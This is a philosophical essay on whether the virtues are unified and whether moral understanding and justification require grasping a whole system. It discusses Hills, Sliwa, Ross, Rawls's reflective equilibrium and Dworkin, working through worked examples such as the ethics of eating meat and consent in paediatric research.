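Bailey thinks the virtues are all connected, but some are closer to each other than others. Kindness, generosity and compassion are close because each requires a person to stop thinking about himself and understand how things are for someone else, so practising one is likely to improve the others. Honesty and justice are somewhat further apart, and it is fairly easy to imagine a just person who tells small lies. Courage and temperance are distant but still connected, since courage is close to fortitude, fortitude to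 patience, and patience to temperance.

On this view, full virtue is an ideal that would require all the virtues, but a person can deserve to be called generous without being exceptionally honest. Some virtues are more closely connected than others, so a failure of compassion would be stronger evidence about someone's kindness than a failure of temperance would. How closely a virtue is connected to the others can also vary with the situation. Being generous to a friend requires knowing what he wants, but a man who sends Oxfam a large cheque every year need not know much about the people it will help.

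Philosophers who group the virtues in this way do not all choose the same groups. Gulliford and Roberts, in *Exploring the unity of the virtues*, distinguish virtues of intelligent caring, of willpower and of humility. They put justice and compassion in the same group, because both are ways of caring intelligently, while Bailey thinks justice and kindness are relatively far apart. Both could be right, since Gulliford and Roberts group virtues by their function, and Bailey is more concerned with what a person has to learn and practise. But it would be useful to know which virtues people tend to have together.

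### Whether moral traits go together

Helzer, Furr and colleagues, in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, collected ratings of 173 students and members of the public in North Carolina from 493 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Most of the 173 also rated themselves. The raters used 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth", covering fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance, concern to do the right thing, and general morality. Scores on all six were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.17 to 0.68 and an average of 0.45. A single factor, which the researchers called global moral character, accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the six scores.

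An average correlation of 0.45 is substantial, but many people can still score high on one trait and low on another. If scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half for one trait has about a 65 per cent chance of being in the top half for another, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. Temperance had the least in common with the other traits. The single factor explained about a quarter of its variation, compared with 71 per cent for general morality.

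These figures may overstate the connection between specific virtues. Two of the six scores measured morality in general, so they were bound to overlap with the others. Raters who thought well of a person overall may also have rated that person higher on every trait. The researchers found that liking did little to explain why different people gave someone similar ratings, but it could still have raised the correlations between traits. However, the ratings do seem to reflect something about how people behave. According to *What is the moral person like?* (2024), people regarded as moral by both themselves and others gave away more money in a laboratory game.

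Helzer and colleagues also compared the pattern of each person's strengths and weaknesses. Even after they subtracted the average pattern, people's views of their own fairness, honesty, compassion and temperance correlated at 0.32 with other people's views of them. So besides differing in how moral they are overall, people seem to be better at some parts of morality than others, and their friends can partly tell which. This agreement was weaker among the students, whose friends did not agree significantly with one another.

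These results count against the assumption that a serious weakness in one virtue makes the others completely unreliable. They do not directly test reciprocity, a weaker claim about people who have a virtue fully, and perhaps nobody in the study did. A defender of reciprocity can also say that someone who is compassionate but unfair has only an imitation of compassion, and no questionnaire could refute that.

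### A judgement by someone with incomplete virtue

Suppose the executor is excellent at understanding people's feelings but poor at fairness. On the morning after the funeral, he judges that he should sit with Ada for an hour, because she is lonely and nobody else needs him. He is right, and he has noticed the facts that make him right. Ada needs company regardless of what he would have done about Ben's piano. McDowell's argument shows only that his sensitivity will fail him in some situation, which need not be this one.

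How often a person who lacks fairness judges wrongly depends on how often fairness matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it affects the answer in one in ten of the cases he meets, and that he misjudges half of those. He will then be right 95 per cent of the time. If he has five independent weaknesses of this size, and any one mistake spoils a judgement, he will be right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). So incomplete virtue can make a person a rather poor judge overall, even if he is dependable in cases his weaknesses do not affect.

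The greater danger is that he may not know which cases those are. If he never notices people's rights, keeping Ben's piano from Ben will seem as clearly right to him as sitting with Ada, and an observer might say he was lucky to be right about the visit. This is probably the best reason to think that judging one case requires more than the virtue it most obviously calls for. A judge needs some sensitivity even to considerations that turn out to be absent, because otherwise he has no grounds for thinking they are absent.

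But noticing that fairness may be at stake is much easier than being fair, because it does not require knowing how to settle the question. People who lack a virtue often recognise the situations that call for it, as a coward usually knows when he is in danger. People can also fail to notice these situations for reasons that have little to do with character. In an experiment that Badhwar describes, 80 per cent of people helped an apparently injured man to pick up his books, but only 15 per cent did so when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. She suggests that pleasant surroundings may make people more likely to notice that someone needs help. If so, a kind person may miss on a noisy street what a less kind person would notice on a quiet one.

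An executor who knows that he is soft-hearted can take precautions without becoming fully just. He can read the will again before he promises Ada anything, and if he finds Ben's name in it, he can ask a solicitor what Ben is owed.

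## Whether moral understanding comes in pieces

Suppose the solicitor says that the piano belongs to Ben and that the executor must have it delivered. The executor now knows what to do, but he may not understand why Ben's claim comes before Ada's attachment. To understand that, he may need only one more fact, that his dead friend chose Ben. Or he may need to understand inheritance, property and justice, in which case nobody could understand one moral verdict without understanding much of morality.

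### One fact or a whole subject

Philosophers distinguish understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down, from understanding a subject, such as politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes that Duncan Pritchard once called the first kind "atomistic" and the second "holistic". A student who memorises facts from a history textbook may know a lot and still not understand the period, because she cannot say how one event led to another.

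Jonathan Kvanvig, whose work helped revive interest in understanding, concluded that it consists largely in seeing such connections. Khalifa, in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, quotes his view that it requires grasping "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information". Catherine Elgin holds that a single proposition gets its standing from the coherent body of information it belongs to. If that is true of moral propositions, the executor cannot understand "Ben should have the piano" by itself.

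Elgin (1999), in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, calls understanding "holistic", but she thinks people can understand something before they complete a system. She says that we start with what we think we know and build from there. One of her examples is a second grader who believes that humans descended from apes. This is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not quite an ape, yet the child has some grasp of evolution. So even the understanding of a subject can begin with a few connected claims, some of them wrong.

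Understanding why one thing happened seems to require still less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), we typically make sense even of an isolated event by connecting it with others, as when someone realises the coffee spilled because a knee jostled the table. That takes two events and a link between them. Plato seems to have thought that complete understanding traces back to the Form of the Good, which is a much higher standard, but people who know that the knee caused the spill do not usually feel they are missing anything.

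Khalifa grants that someone who grasps more connections understands better, but he thinks scientific practice explains this without any appeal to coherence. Scientists consider the plausible explanations of something, compare them against the evidence, and believe the one it best supports. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis, they used a questionnaire about diet, travel, drugs and contact with animals to look for other causes. They also had to explain how bacteria could survive in stomach acid, which most doctors thought impossible, and found that the bacteria burrow under the mucous layer and neutralise the acid around them. They had to address the rival explanations and this one related belief, but not the whole of medicine. Similarly, the executor may only have to see why the will matters and why Ada's long care of the piano does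 not make it hers, without considering the rest of property law.

### Eleanor and the meat

Alison Hills has given the most detailed account of what it takes to understand why an act is right or wrong. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses one of her examples at length. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Suppose the friend is right, since nobody can understand why something is wrong if it isn't.

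Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". She allows that Eleanor can gain knowledge from it, but not understanding. Let *p* be the claim that eating meat is wrong and *q* the reason, say that modern animal farming is cruel. To understand why *p*, Eleanor must believe that *p* and that *q* is why, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

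1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probably true;
4. conclude from a similar reason, *q*′, that a similar claim, *p*′, is true;
5. given *p*, name *q* as the explanation;
6. given *p*′, name *q*′ as the explanation.

Eleanor can do very little of this with only her friend's verdict. She turns down the roast chicken at dinner, and when her brother asks why, she can only say that a friend told her to. When he offers her an omelette instead, she has to ring the friend again to ask whether she should eat it.

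Suppose the friend adds that modern farming is cruel. Eleanor can repeat this to her brother, so she has the fifth ability and something like the second. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake. If her brother says that the eggs in the omelette came from hens in tiny cages, she ought to see that the same reason counts against it, although it contains no meat. If he offers her venison from a wild deer that died instantly, she ought to see that the cruelty of farming is no objection to it, though there may be others. Someone who has memorised the sentence without grasping the reason could easily get both cases wrong. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice and can hardly pick up from being told.

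### How many similar cases

Hills requires Eleanor to handle cases that are "similar to but not identical" to the first, without saying how many or how similar. If the cases are nearly identical, the demand is trivial. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* borrows from Sliwa the story of Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive new suit, and phones a friend to ask whether to save the child. If Sam had to phone again because the next person in the lake was a short adult, or because his own suit was older this time, he clearly would not understand why he should have saved the child.

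At the other extreme, the demand covers most of morality. Suppose that ten yes-or-no factors describe every case, and that two cases are similar if they differ in one factor. Eleanor then has to handle 10 of the 1,023 other combinations. She has to handle 55 if similar cases can differ in up to two factors, and 175 if they can differ in up to three. Anyone who tests moral competence, in a person or a language model, has to choose how much the test cases can differ from the original.

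The kind of difference between cases probably matters more than the number of differences. Eleanor can get from chicken to eggs, and from eggs to foie gras, by asking how the animals live. But to judge a laboratory that makes mice ill in order to test a cancer drug, she must compare the suffering of mice with the suffering of patients, and nothing her friend told her about farms will help. Here a local ability begins to require wider knowledge. Still, having no idea what to think about the mice doesn't show that she fails to understand what is wrong with her dinner, since that judgement doesn't require weighing the suffering of patients.

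On Hills's list, understanding one case does not require understanding every similar case. If it did, Eleanor would have to understand almost everything, because eggs are similar to meat, wool is similar to eggs, and enough small steps lead from wool to almost anything. She must draw and explain the right conclusion about eggs, but she does not need all six abilities with respect to eggs, which would bring in wool. The requirement therefore extends only one step from the original case.

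A person can understand even a single verdict more or less deeply. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, describes a couple, Sue and Joe, who are deciding whether to invite Sue's ageing mother to live with them. Joe sees the two main considerations, the mother's welfare and the strain on the marriage. Sue also sees the stress on the children, the effect on her social life, and the temptation a meat-eating grandmother may pose to a vegan household. Both rightly conclude that they should invite her. If a friend asks whether the children matter, Sue can explain why they do and why they don't change the conclusion, whereas Joe can only repeat his two considerations.

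So Sue understands the decision better. But Waggoner thinks Joe may find it easier to carry out, because someone who feels the force of every opposing reason may waver. If this is right, understanding a decision more fully can make it harder to act well, though it would presumably still help Sue if the facts changed. Even Sue's understanding covers only one family's decision.

### Taking a friend's word

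Hills does not think people should always refuse moral testimony. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it except in egregious cases. Jones thinks Peter should believe women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he cannot see why. Hills points out that Peter's adviser need only be right about this question, not about everything.

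Hills thinks Peter misses out on moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right may mean well, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits disagrees. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, and Markovits thinks moral advice can work in the same way. Hills replies that this makes it hard to see what the adviser has that the person taking her advice lacks.

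Robert Howell's objection to moral testimony comes closer to requiring a grasp of the whole. He thinks virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and that a judgement taken from someone else may be "cognitively isolated" from the rest. For example, Eleanor might believe that eating meat is wrong and feel nothing when she passes a lorry full of pigs. Hills answers that a judgement taken from someone else need not be isolated, and that people can also reach isolated judgements by themselves. Someone may "just see" that stem cell research is all right without connecting this to anything else they believe. She adds that a person could start by trusting a reliable friend and integrate the judgement with the rest later.

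Sliwa goes further and denies that moral testimony is a special problem. She thinks Sam's phone call disturbs us because he doesn't know that he should save a drowning child, not because he asks. More ordinary requests for advice seem sensible. One engaged couple, for example, suspect that their own interests are affecting their judgement, so they ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding.

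People may also ask for advice because someone else is better at seeing a particular kind of thing. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at many of them until they can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice at spotting unfairness than an only child. If Sliwa is right, people acquire moral discernment unevenly, one kind of case at a time, and can make up for gaps by consulting each other.

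Testimony may sometimes even supply understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that it can do so when the hearer's own background knowledge contributes significantly to that understanding. A vet who had never thought about where her meat came from might need only one sentence about how farms keep pigs. Eleanor, who knows less about animals, might understand little from the same sentence. So how much a person can understand from one sentence depends on how much else she already knows, though the vet is drawing on knowledge of pigs and not of ethics in general.

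### Knowledge instead of abilities

Some philosophers think that Hills makes understanding too different from knowledge. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, holds that understanding why an act is wrong is the same as knowing why it is wrong. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma mocks the talkative Miss Bates at a picnic, and Mr Knightley tells her that she has behaved badly. He points out that Miss Bates is poor and used to be better off, that she has known Emma since infancy, and that Emma laughed at her in front of her niece. On Riaz's view, Mr Knightley understands why Emma acted wrongly because he knows that these facts made it wrong. To count as understanding this in a philosophical discussion, he might also have to know why they made it wrong, but he does not need to know that in his conversation with Emma.

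Hills thinks that a person can have understanding without knowledge. Suppose a school receives a batch of wildly inaccurate textbooks, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why he was evil but does not know it, because she could easily have picked up a different book. Riaz replies that many people would say she knows it too. The philosopher John Hawthorne imagines six children looking up the capital of Austria in six books, only one of which is right. When he asks people which child knows the answer, they pick the one whose book says Vienna.

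If Riaz is right, moral understanding can come in very small pieces, each the knowledge that one thing is so because of another. This may make understanding too easy to acquire. Once the friend has explained about farming, Eleanor seems to know that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel, even if she then eats the omelette without a thought. Riaz can reply that understanding comes in degrees and Eleanor has only a little.

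Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, tries to explain what more Eleanor needs. Sliwa identifies the general capacity for moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Waggoner notes that for Sliwa even a gut feeling that something is wrong can be an instance of moral understanding. A person could then understand a wrong he could not explain to anyone, such as a humiliation he had once suffered.

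According to Sliwa, understanding why a particular thing is wrong requires "a sufficient amount of knowledge", and how much is sufficient depends on the context. Palmira quotes her comparison of Eleanor and Mary in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*. Both know that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel. But Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and knows what farms look like and what animals need, so she can distinguish various ways farming might be cruel and say which actually occur.

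Palmira objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To understand why slavery is wrong, a person must rule out the possibility that some people are slaves by nature, but can ignore the possibility that aliens have blue beards. Palmira thinks that to tell which possibilities are relevant, the person must know enough about the context. How much is enough depends on a further context, which the person must also know enough about, and so on. Nobody could then understand why anything was wrong without ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

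Palmira offers this as a reason to reject Sliwa's account, not as a demand on people who make moral judgements. Either way, it relies on the assumption that someone who attends to the right possibilities without knowing anything about the context must have been lucky, which seems doubtful. A person with a decent upbringing may reliably ignore the aliens without any belief about which context she is in, just as Dretske's observer sees the colour of the walls without checking the light.

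### Seeing why, and seeing what to do about it

Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that all these accounts omit something, because they concern only the explanation of moral facts. He imagines a hedge fund manager who is considering buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. The manager sees that this would be wrong, and why: he could never justify it to the people who would have to go without. But he concludes that he should do it anyway, because he thinks he should do whatever makes the most money.

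Dishaw counts the manager's failure to conclude that he should not raise the price as a failure of understanding, though one might object that he understands and simply doesn't care. Dishaw compares him with a second manager who draws that conclusion but cannot resist the profit, and whose failure is therefore one of motivation. The first manager could explain why a hundred schemes are wrong, and probably pass all six of Hills's tests, without ever seeing a scheme's wrongness as a reason to drop it.

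On Dishaw's view, a person can also understand how several contributory reasons bear on a decision and still reach the wrong overall verdict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Suppose he ought to stay but decides to go. He can't understand why going is right, because it isn't, or why staying is right, because he doesn't believe it is. Yet he appreciates his mother's need and his comrades' sacrifices, and Dishaw thinks it would be harsh to deny that he has any moral understanding. This understanding doesn't require a theory of the reasons either. Someone who remembers that he promised to help a friend move, and starts looking for suitable clothes, understands how the promise bears on his morning, whatever the correct explanation of promising is.

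A critic might reply that the manager can't understand why the price rise is wrong unless he fully understands what wrongness is. Dishaw thinks this requirement is too strong. Alice can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, even if Alice doesn't realise that ophthalmologists are doctors. Her ignorance would matter only if Zoe had chosen the job for the prestige of being a doctor. So an imperfect grasp of a concept is often good enough. But a person must still grasp the concept to some degree, and several philosophers have doubted that anyone can grasp moral concepts one at a time.

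### Deposits and the social order

Immanuel Kant discussed a man who wants to keep a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. If everyone felt free to deny such deposits, Kant argued, nobody would make them, so the man cannot consistently will that everyone do the same. G. W. F. Hegel, in an essay on natural law from 1802–3, asked what would be contradictory about a world without deposits. There is a contradiction only if we assume that property should exist, and Kant's test does not establish that. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel argued that duties get their content from "ethical life", by which he meant the institutions of the family, the economy and the state.

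The English philosopher F. H. Bradley developed this idea in "My Station and Its Duties", a chapter of his *Ethical Studies* (1876). He thought that a person considered apart from any community is an abstraction, since even the language he thinks in comes from other people. A person's duties depend on his place in the community, and that place makes sense only in relation to the others.

Someone who thinks that judging requires a grasp of the whole could use these ideas as follows:

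1. To judge that a borrower owes his friend a deposit, a person must understand what a deposit is.
2. Deposits make sense only within a practice of owning and lending.
3. That practice makes sense only within a whole social order.
4. So the person must understand the whole social order.

The first two premises are plausible, and the third may be. But the third is only a claim about dependence, while the conclusion is about what someone must know. Suppose a child buys a loaf with a coin worth more than the loaf. The coin is money only because shops, banks, a government and millions of strangers treat it as money, and the child could not describe this arrangement. Yet she knows that the baker owes her change. If he keeps it, she can judge that he has cheated her, explain why, and recognise the same trick at the butcher's. She can handle her part of the arrangement competently without understanding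 the whole.

Hegel and Bradley both accepted something like this. Hegel wrote that in an ethical community it is easy to say what a person must do, because the duties of his position are familiar to him. He described the ordinary citizen's attitude to the state as trust, which may or may not develop into educated insight. He also thought philosophy comes too late to tell the world how it ought to be. Bradley held that a good person has made the moral spirit of his community his own, and usually judges particular cases by intuition rather than by reasoning from principles.

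Bradley saw the reply's limit and admitted that a person's community may itself be rotten. A clerk in a slave port could know the duties of his station perfectly, carry them out every day, and still not see that anything is wrong. He probably wouldn't need to survey the social order to see it, since a walk through the hold of one ship might be enough.

### Moral language in fragments

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre raised the more troubling possibility that the whole system no longer exists. He asks us to imagine that mobs burn down laboratories and destroy scientific books, and that later generations try to revive science from torn pages and instruments whose purpose nobody remembers. They argue about relativity and evolution, and their children memorize bits of the periodic table, but none of them is doing science. MacIntyre claims that our moral language is in much the same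 state. Moral rules once belonged to a scheme, derived from Aristotle, in which they showed people how to become what they could be if they fulfilled their purpose as human beings. Modern philosophers kept the rules but gave up the idea that humans have such a purpose. MacIntyre thinks this is why arguments about war and abortion never end. Each side reasons validly from its premises, but nobody knows how to weigh them against the other side's.

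If MacIntyre is right, the comparison with the child and her coin is less reassuring, because people could go on using moral words fluently after the words had lost their sense. He gives the example of taboo. When Captain Cook's sailors asked why Polynesian men and women would not eat together, people told them it was taboo and could say little more. Some forty years later, King Kamehameha II easily abolished the taboos in Hawaii, and MacIntyre took this ease as a sign that the rules had long since lost the background that once explained them.

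But the example also suggests how to tell a fragment from a working concept. The sailors got no explanation that they could follow or apply to a new case, so the people they asked apparently lacked the abilities on Hills's list. By contrast, Eleanor and a pig farmer may disagree about whether to eat bacon and still agree that a certain shed is what we call "cruel", explain that the pigs don't have room to turn round, and say what would have to change. They can do this without a shared theory of human purpose.

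MacIntyre could reply that the trouble begins only when such concepts conflict. Two people arguing about abortion may start from different places, one from a woman's right over her own body and the other from the wrongness of killing the innocent. Each may follow the other's reasoning and still have no idea how to compare the two starting points. If these are remnants of different moral systems, knowing where they came from might help explain why the argument is stuck. But neither person needs that history to see that the other would be wrong to lie about the medical facts.

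## Justifying one judgement without a complete theory

Suppose one of the two does lie about the medical facts. His opponent says that this was wrong, because a woman who is deciding whether to have an abortion needs to know the truth. A sceptic asks why her needs matter. The opponent answers that people should be able to make such decisions for themselves, and the sceptic asks why that is so. Since he can go on like this indefinitely, he may conclude that nobody is ever justified in a moral judgement. His argument is an instance of the regress argument:

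1. A person is justified in a judgement only if she has a good reason for it.
2. A reason is good only if she is justified in accepting it, which takes a further reason.
3. So the chain of reasons goes on for ever, returns to something already in it, or stops at something she accepts without a reason.
4. None of these can justify the judgement.

A few philosophers defend endless chains of justification, but most try to explain how a chain can acceptably stop or return to itself. Foundationalists think a chain can stop at beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. Coherentists think beliefs can support one another, provided they form a large web and not a small circle.

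A complete moral theory would not by itself answer the sceptic. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, describes a common picture of justification as a pyramid, in which each moral claim rests on a more general one, up to something like the master principles of Kant and Mill. But the sceptic can also ask what justifies the master principle. If it needs no further support, someone has to explain why only the most general claim can stand without it, and why a specific claim such as "she needs to know the truth" cannot.

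### Where the reasons stop

Ross (1930) holds in *The Right and the Good* that several moral claims are self-evident, including the claim that keeping a promise is prima facie right. People come to see this as they come to see that two and two make four, so it need not be obvious to a small child. They find that two matches and two more make four matches, and that the same goes for balls on a wire, until they grasp that this is the nature of two and two. Similarly, they see that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then another, and only later grasp the general principle. So a girl who has promised to return a friend's book can see that she has some reason to return it before she has any principle about promises.

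For Ross, an overall verdict, by contrast, is never certain, partly because we may have missed some features of the act and partly because no principle tells us how to combine the features we do know about. Even if someone knew exactly how much an act would help her benefactors and harm strangers, she could not deduce whether it was right on the whole. Ross compares this to judging a poem, since nobody works out how beautiful a poem is from a list of its merits and faults. In geometry, however, a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever else is true of it.

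If Ross is right, even a complete theory would not make a verdict certain. A judge with a completed version of Ross's list of duties would be less likely to overlook something, but she would still have to decide which duty was more pressing in the case before her, and that decision would be a fallible opinion.

Robert Audi defends a more moderate intuitionism. He defines a self-evident truth as one that a person is justified in believing if she understands it adequately. She might still not believe it, and further evidence could defeat her justification. Ross thought that the basic principles of duty could not be proved, but Audi thinks that people can sometimes argue for a self-evident principle, for example by deriving the duty to keep promises from Kant's idea that we must not treat people merely as means. A belief can then have some support of its own and gain more from a person's other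 beliefs.

Both versions face the difficulty that careful people find different things self-evident. On Ross's reading, Moore thought it self-evident that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross replied by imagining that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with the other consequences equally good. He did not believe one extra unit could justify breaking the promise. Utilitarians object that breaking promises also weakens trust, so the other consequences are never equal. Ross answered that we can raise the second man's benefit until it slightly exceeds that loss as well. He also imagined two men dying alone together, so that breaking a promise could not affect anyone else's trust.

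Many people agree with Ross about these cases, but a determined utilitarian will say that the promise-maker should produce the extra unit of good. Ross could then only ask him to think again, as he asked readers who doubted his principles. Yet Ross used judgements about cases to test a principle that supposedly needed no testing. He called the convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics", and accepted that some of them must be rejected when they conflict with others that survive reflection better.

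### Adjusting beliefs until they fit

John Rawls made a similar procedure famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgements, the ones we make in conditions that favour good judgement, such as when we are calm and have nothing to gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these judgements can be about anything from a single situation to a first principle. A person compares them with principles that might explain them and, when the two conflict, revises whichever seems less credible. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her judgements and principles all fit together, though something may later disturb it.

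Suppose a paediatrician believes three things about Ruth, a healthy five-year-old whose parents have agreed to let her take part in a study of leukaemia:

- **A.** It would be permissible to take a little of Ruth's blood for the study.
- **B.** Nobody may be a research subject without giving informed consent.
- **C.** Ruth cannot give informed consent.

These cannot all be true. If the paediatrician gives up A, she must oppose nearly all research on young children that does not benefit them directly, and doctors will know less about how to treat them. Giving up C would require surprising evidence about what five-year-olds understand. So she revises B to say that nobody may be a research subject without giving informed consent, except when the person cannot give it, the risk is minimal and a guardian agrees.

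The paediatrician then thinks of an old man with severe dementia who shouts and pulls his arm away when a nurse brings the needle. The risk is minimal and his daughter has agreed, so the revised principle allows the nurse to hold him down. The paediatrician is sure that this would be wrong, so she adds the condition that the subject must not resist. This condition also applies to Ruth. The paediatrician must now conclude that if Ruth screams at the needle, the study cannot take her blood, a conclusion she had not considered before thinking about the old man.

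So far this equilibrium is narrow, since it involves only judgements and principles. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's idea, described a wide equilibrium that also includes background theories and the arguments for rival principles. A utilitarian colleague might point out that the study could save hundreds of children, which seems to matter more than a minute of screaming. A historian might describe researchers who misjudged the safety of their experiments. The paediatrician could also ask why consent matters. If it matters because people have authority over their own bodies, she needs to know how much authority a five-year-old has. If it matters because it protects people from reckless researchers, an independent committee might protect Ruth better than her parents can.

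Every kind of belief is open to revision. The encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person who finds a conflict among their beliefs should give up whatever seems, after thorough reflection, least likely to be true, whether that is a judgement, a principle or a background belief. Even the convictions that Rawls called "fixed points" can be revised, according to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

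Makin thinks this goes too far. He argues that when a principle conflicts with a strongly held verdict about a case, we are right to reject the principle. In his view, moral theorists mistakenly treat such verdicts as evidence for a theory, and so feel entitled to discard the ones that do not fit. Paw prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not why it is there. By contrast, if telling a story about Jones would hurt her feelings, that is why telling it would be wrong, and someone who sees this does not need a theory to confirm it.

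The paediatrician followed Makin's advice when she thought about the old man. She might also follow it with Ruth, if she is certain that a doctor may take blood from a screaming child. But then she holds strong verdicts about two patients who resist and cannot consent, and she should be able to say how the two cases differ. If she can't, one of her verdicts may be wrong, and she has no obvious reason to refuse to consider this.

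### Before everything has been checked

The paediatrician has not finished her inquiry, and probably never will. On the strictest view, she is therefore not yet justified in thinking that the nurse should leave the old man alone. On that view nobody is justified in any judgement, moral or otherwise, because nobody has ever surveyed all of their beliefs. A hundred independent beliefs can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations. Comparing them two at a time would not be enough, because some conflicts involve three or more. For example, any two of A, B and C are consistent, but all three together are not.

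A coherentist can reply that the paediatrician's beliefs need to cohere, but that she does not need to have checked that they do. This is still too demanding if coherence allows no inconsistency anywhere. In 1965 the logician D. C. Makinson described an author who believes each statement in her book but, knowing how often authors make mistakes, also believes that the book contains at least one error. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each is reasonable. Likewise, some confusion about consent does not cast doubt on everything else the paediatrician believes.

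Even when she discovers a conflict among her beliefs, it need not weaken them all equally. Suppose she was 99 per cent sure of A and of C but only 80 per cent sure of B, and the three were independent. When she learns that they cannot all be true, she should still be about 95 per cent sure of A and of C, but only about 7 per cent sure of B. So a confident judgement about one child can survive a conflict with a less certain principle, even if she hasn't yet found a better principle.

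It seems more reasonable to say that a considered judgement is justified until a conflict appears. (Dancy's idea of a default reason is similar, though it concerns reasons and not beliefs.) But then people could keep a judgement justified by not looking for conflicts, as a researcher might by never asking what happened to his subjects. We should add that a person must have taken reasonable care to find conflicts, and more care when more is at stake. Someone deciding whether to lend a neighbour a ladder can stop looking much sooner than someone drafting rules for experiments on children.

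A judgement also needs some initial credibility, or any whim would be justified until somebody found a problem with it. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, therefore treats the method as a balance between coherentism and a foundationalism with fallible starting points, which brings it close to Audi's view.

### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt, a utilitarian, objected that making beliefs cohere may only rearrange our prejudices. The Tuskegee syphilis study illustrates his worry. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment to see how the disease progressed. A doctor involved might have held beliefs that fit together quite well: that these men would not have sought treatment anyway, that observing them therefore did them no harm, and that the results would benefit others.

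Knight answers that the method takes in background theories and other people's beliefs as well as one person's moral judgements and principles. Here the facts alone challenge the doctor's position. The researchers gave local doctors lists of the men and asked them not to treat anyone listed, which would have been pointless if the men had not wanted treatment. The researchers had not told the men what the study was for either, so the doctor could not claim that they had agreed to it. He could have learned more by asking the men what they thought of it.

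This reply works less well against someone whose prejudice does not depend on a factual mistake. If the doctor thinks that Black men's lives matter less than white men's, medical records will not show that he is wrong. He might be unable to defend this view if asked why skin colour matters, but he might also accept it as a basic principle. Reflective equilibrium cannot guarantee that a person who starts from sufficiently bad judgements will end with good ones.

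But a complete theory offers no better guarantee. If the doctor worked out his principle for every possible case, he would only extend his prejudice to more people. A stranger who knew only that the men were ill, that penicillin would help them and that doctors were keeping it from them would be in a much better position to judge the study. Brandt's objection is therefore a problem for relying on coherence, whether the beliefs cover a few cases or all of them.

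### Hercules and his colleagues

Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has unlimited time and ability, and decides a hard case by constructing the theory that best justifies the law as a whole. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin has Hercules decide a real English case. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a neighbour told her that her husband and children had been in a car crash about two hours earlier. At the hospital she learned that her youngest daughter was dead and saw the injuries of the others. She sued the driver who had caused the crash for the shock she suffered. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident or arrived very soon afterwards, but Mrs McLoughlin had not been at the scene.

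Hercules considers several principles that might justify the earlier decisions. Careless drivers might have to pay only for shock that people suffer at the scene, or for all the harm they could reasonably foresee, or for foreseeable harm unless the cost would be ruinous. He rejects any principle that fits the earlier decisions badly. If more than one remains, he considers how well each fits other parts of the law and which one shows the law in its best moral light.

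On this view, what Mrs McLoughlin is owed may depend on the whole of the law and on much of political morality. Yet even Hercules starts with cases about emotional injury and works outwards, and Dworkin gives a certain priority to a principle's fit with those nearby cases. Human judges do much less than Hercules. In *"Natural" Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) says they may justify only the parts of the law that seem immediately relevant, but it is always relevant to ask whether a wider study would have led to the same conclusion. So a judge need not know the whole system, but she can never dismiss the rest of it in advance as irrelevant.

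Dworkin later extended this view from law to value in general. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2011), he argued that liberty, equality and democracy cannot conflict when we interpret them properly. On his view, we have to work out what all three require together, as if solving simultaneous equations. For example, if liberty is people's freedom to do what they want with what is morally theirs, we cannot tell whether a tax infringes liberty without knowing what justice allows them to keep.

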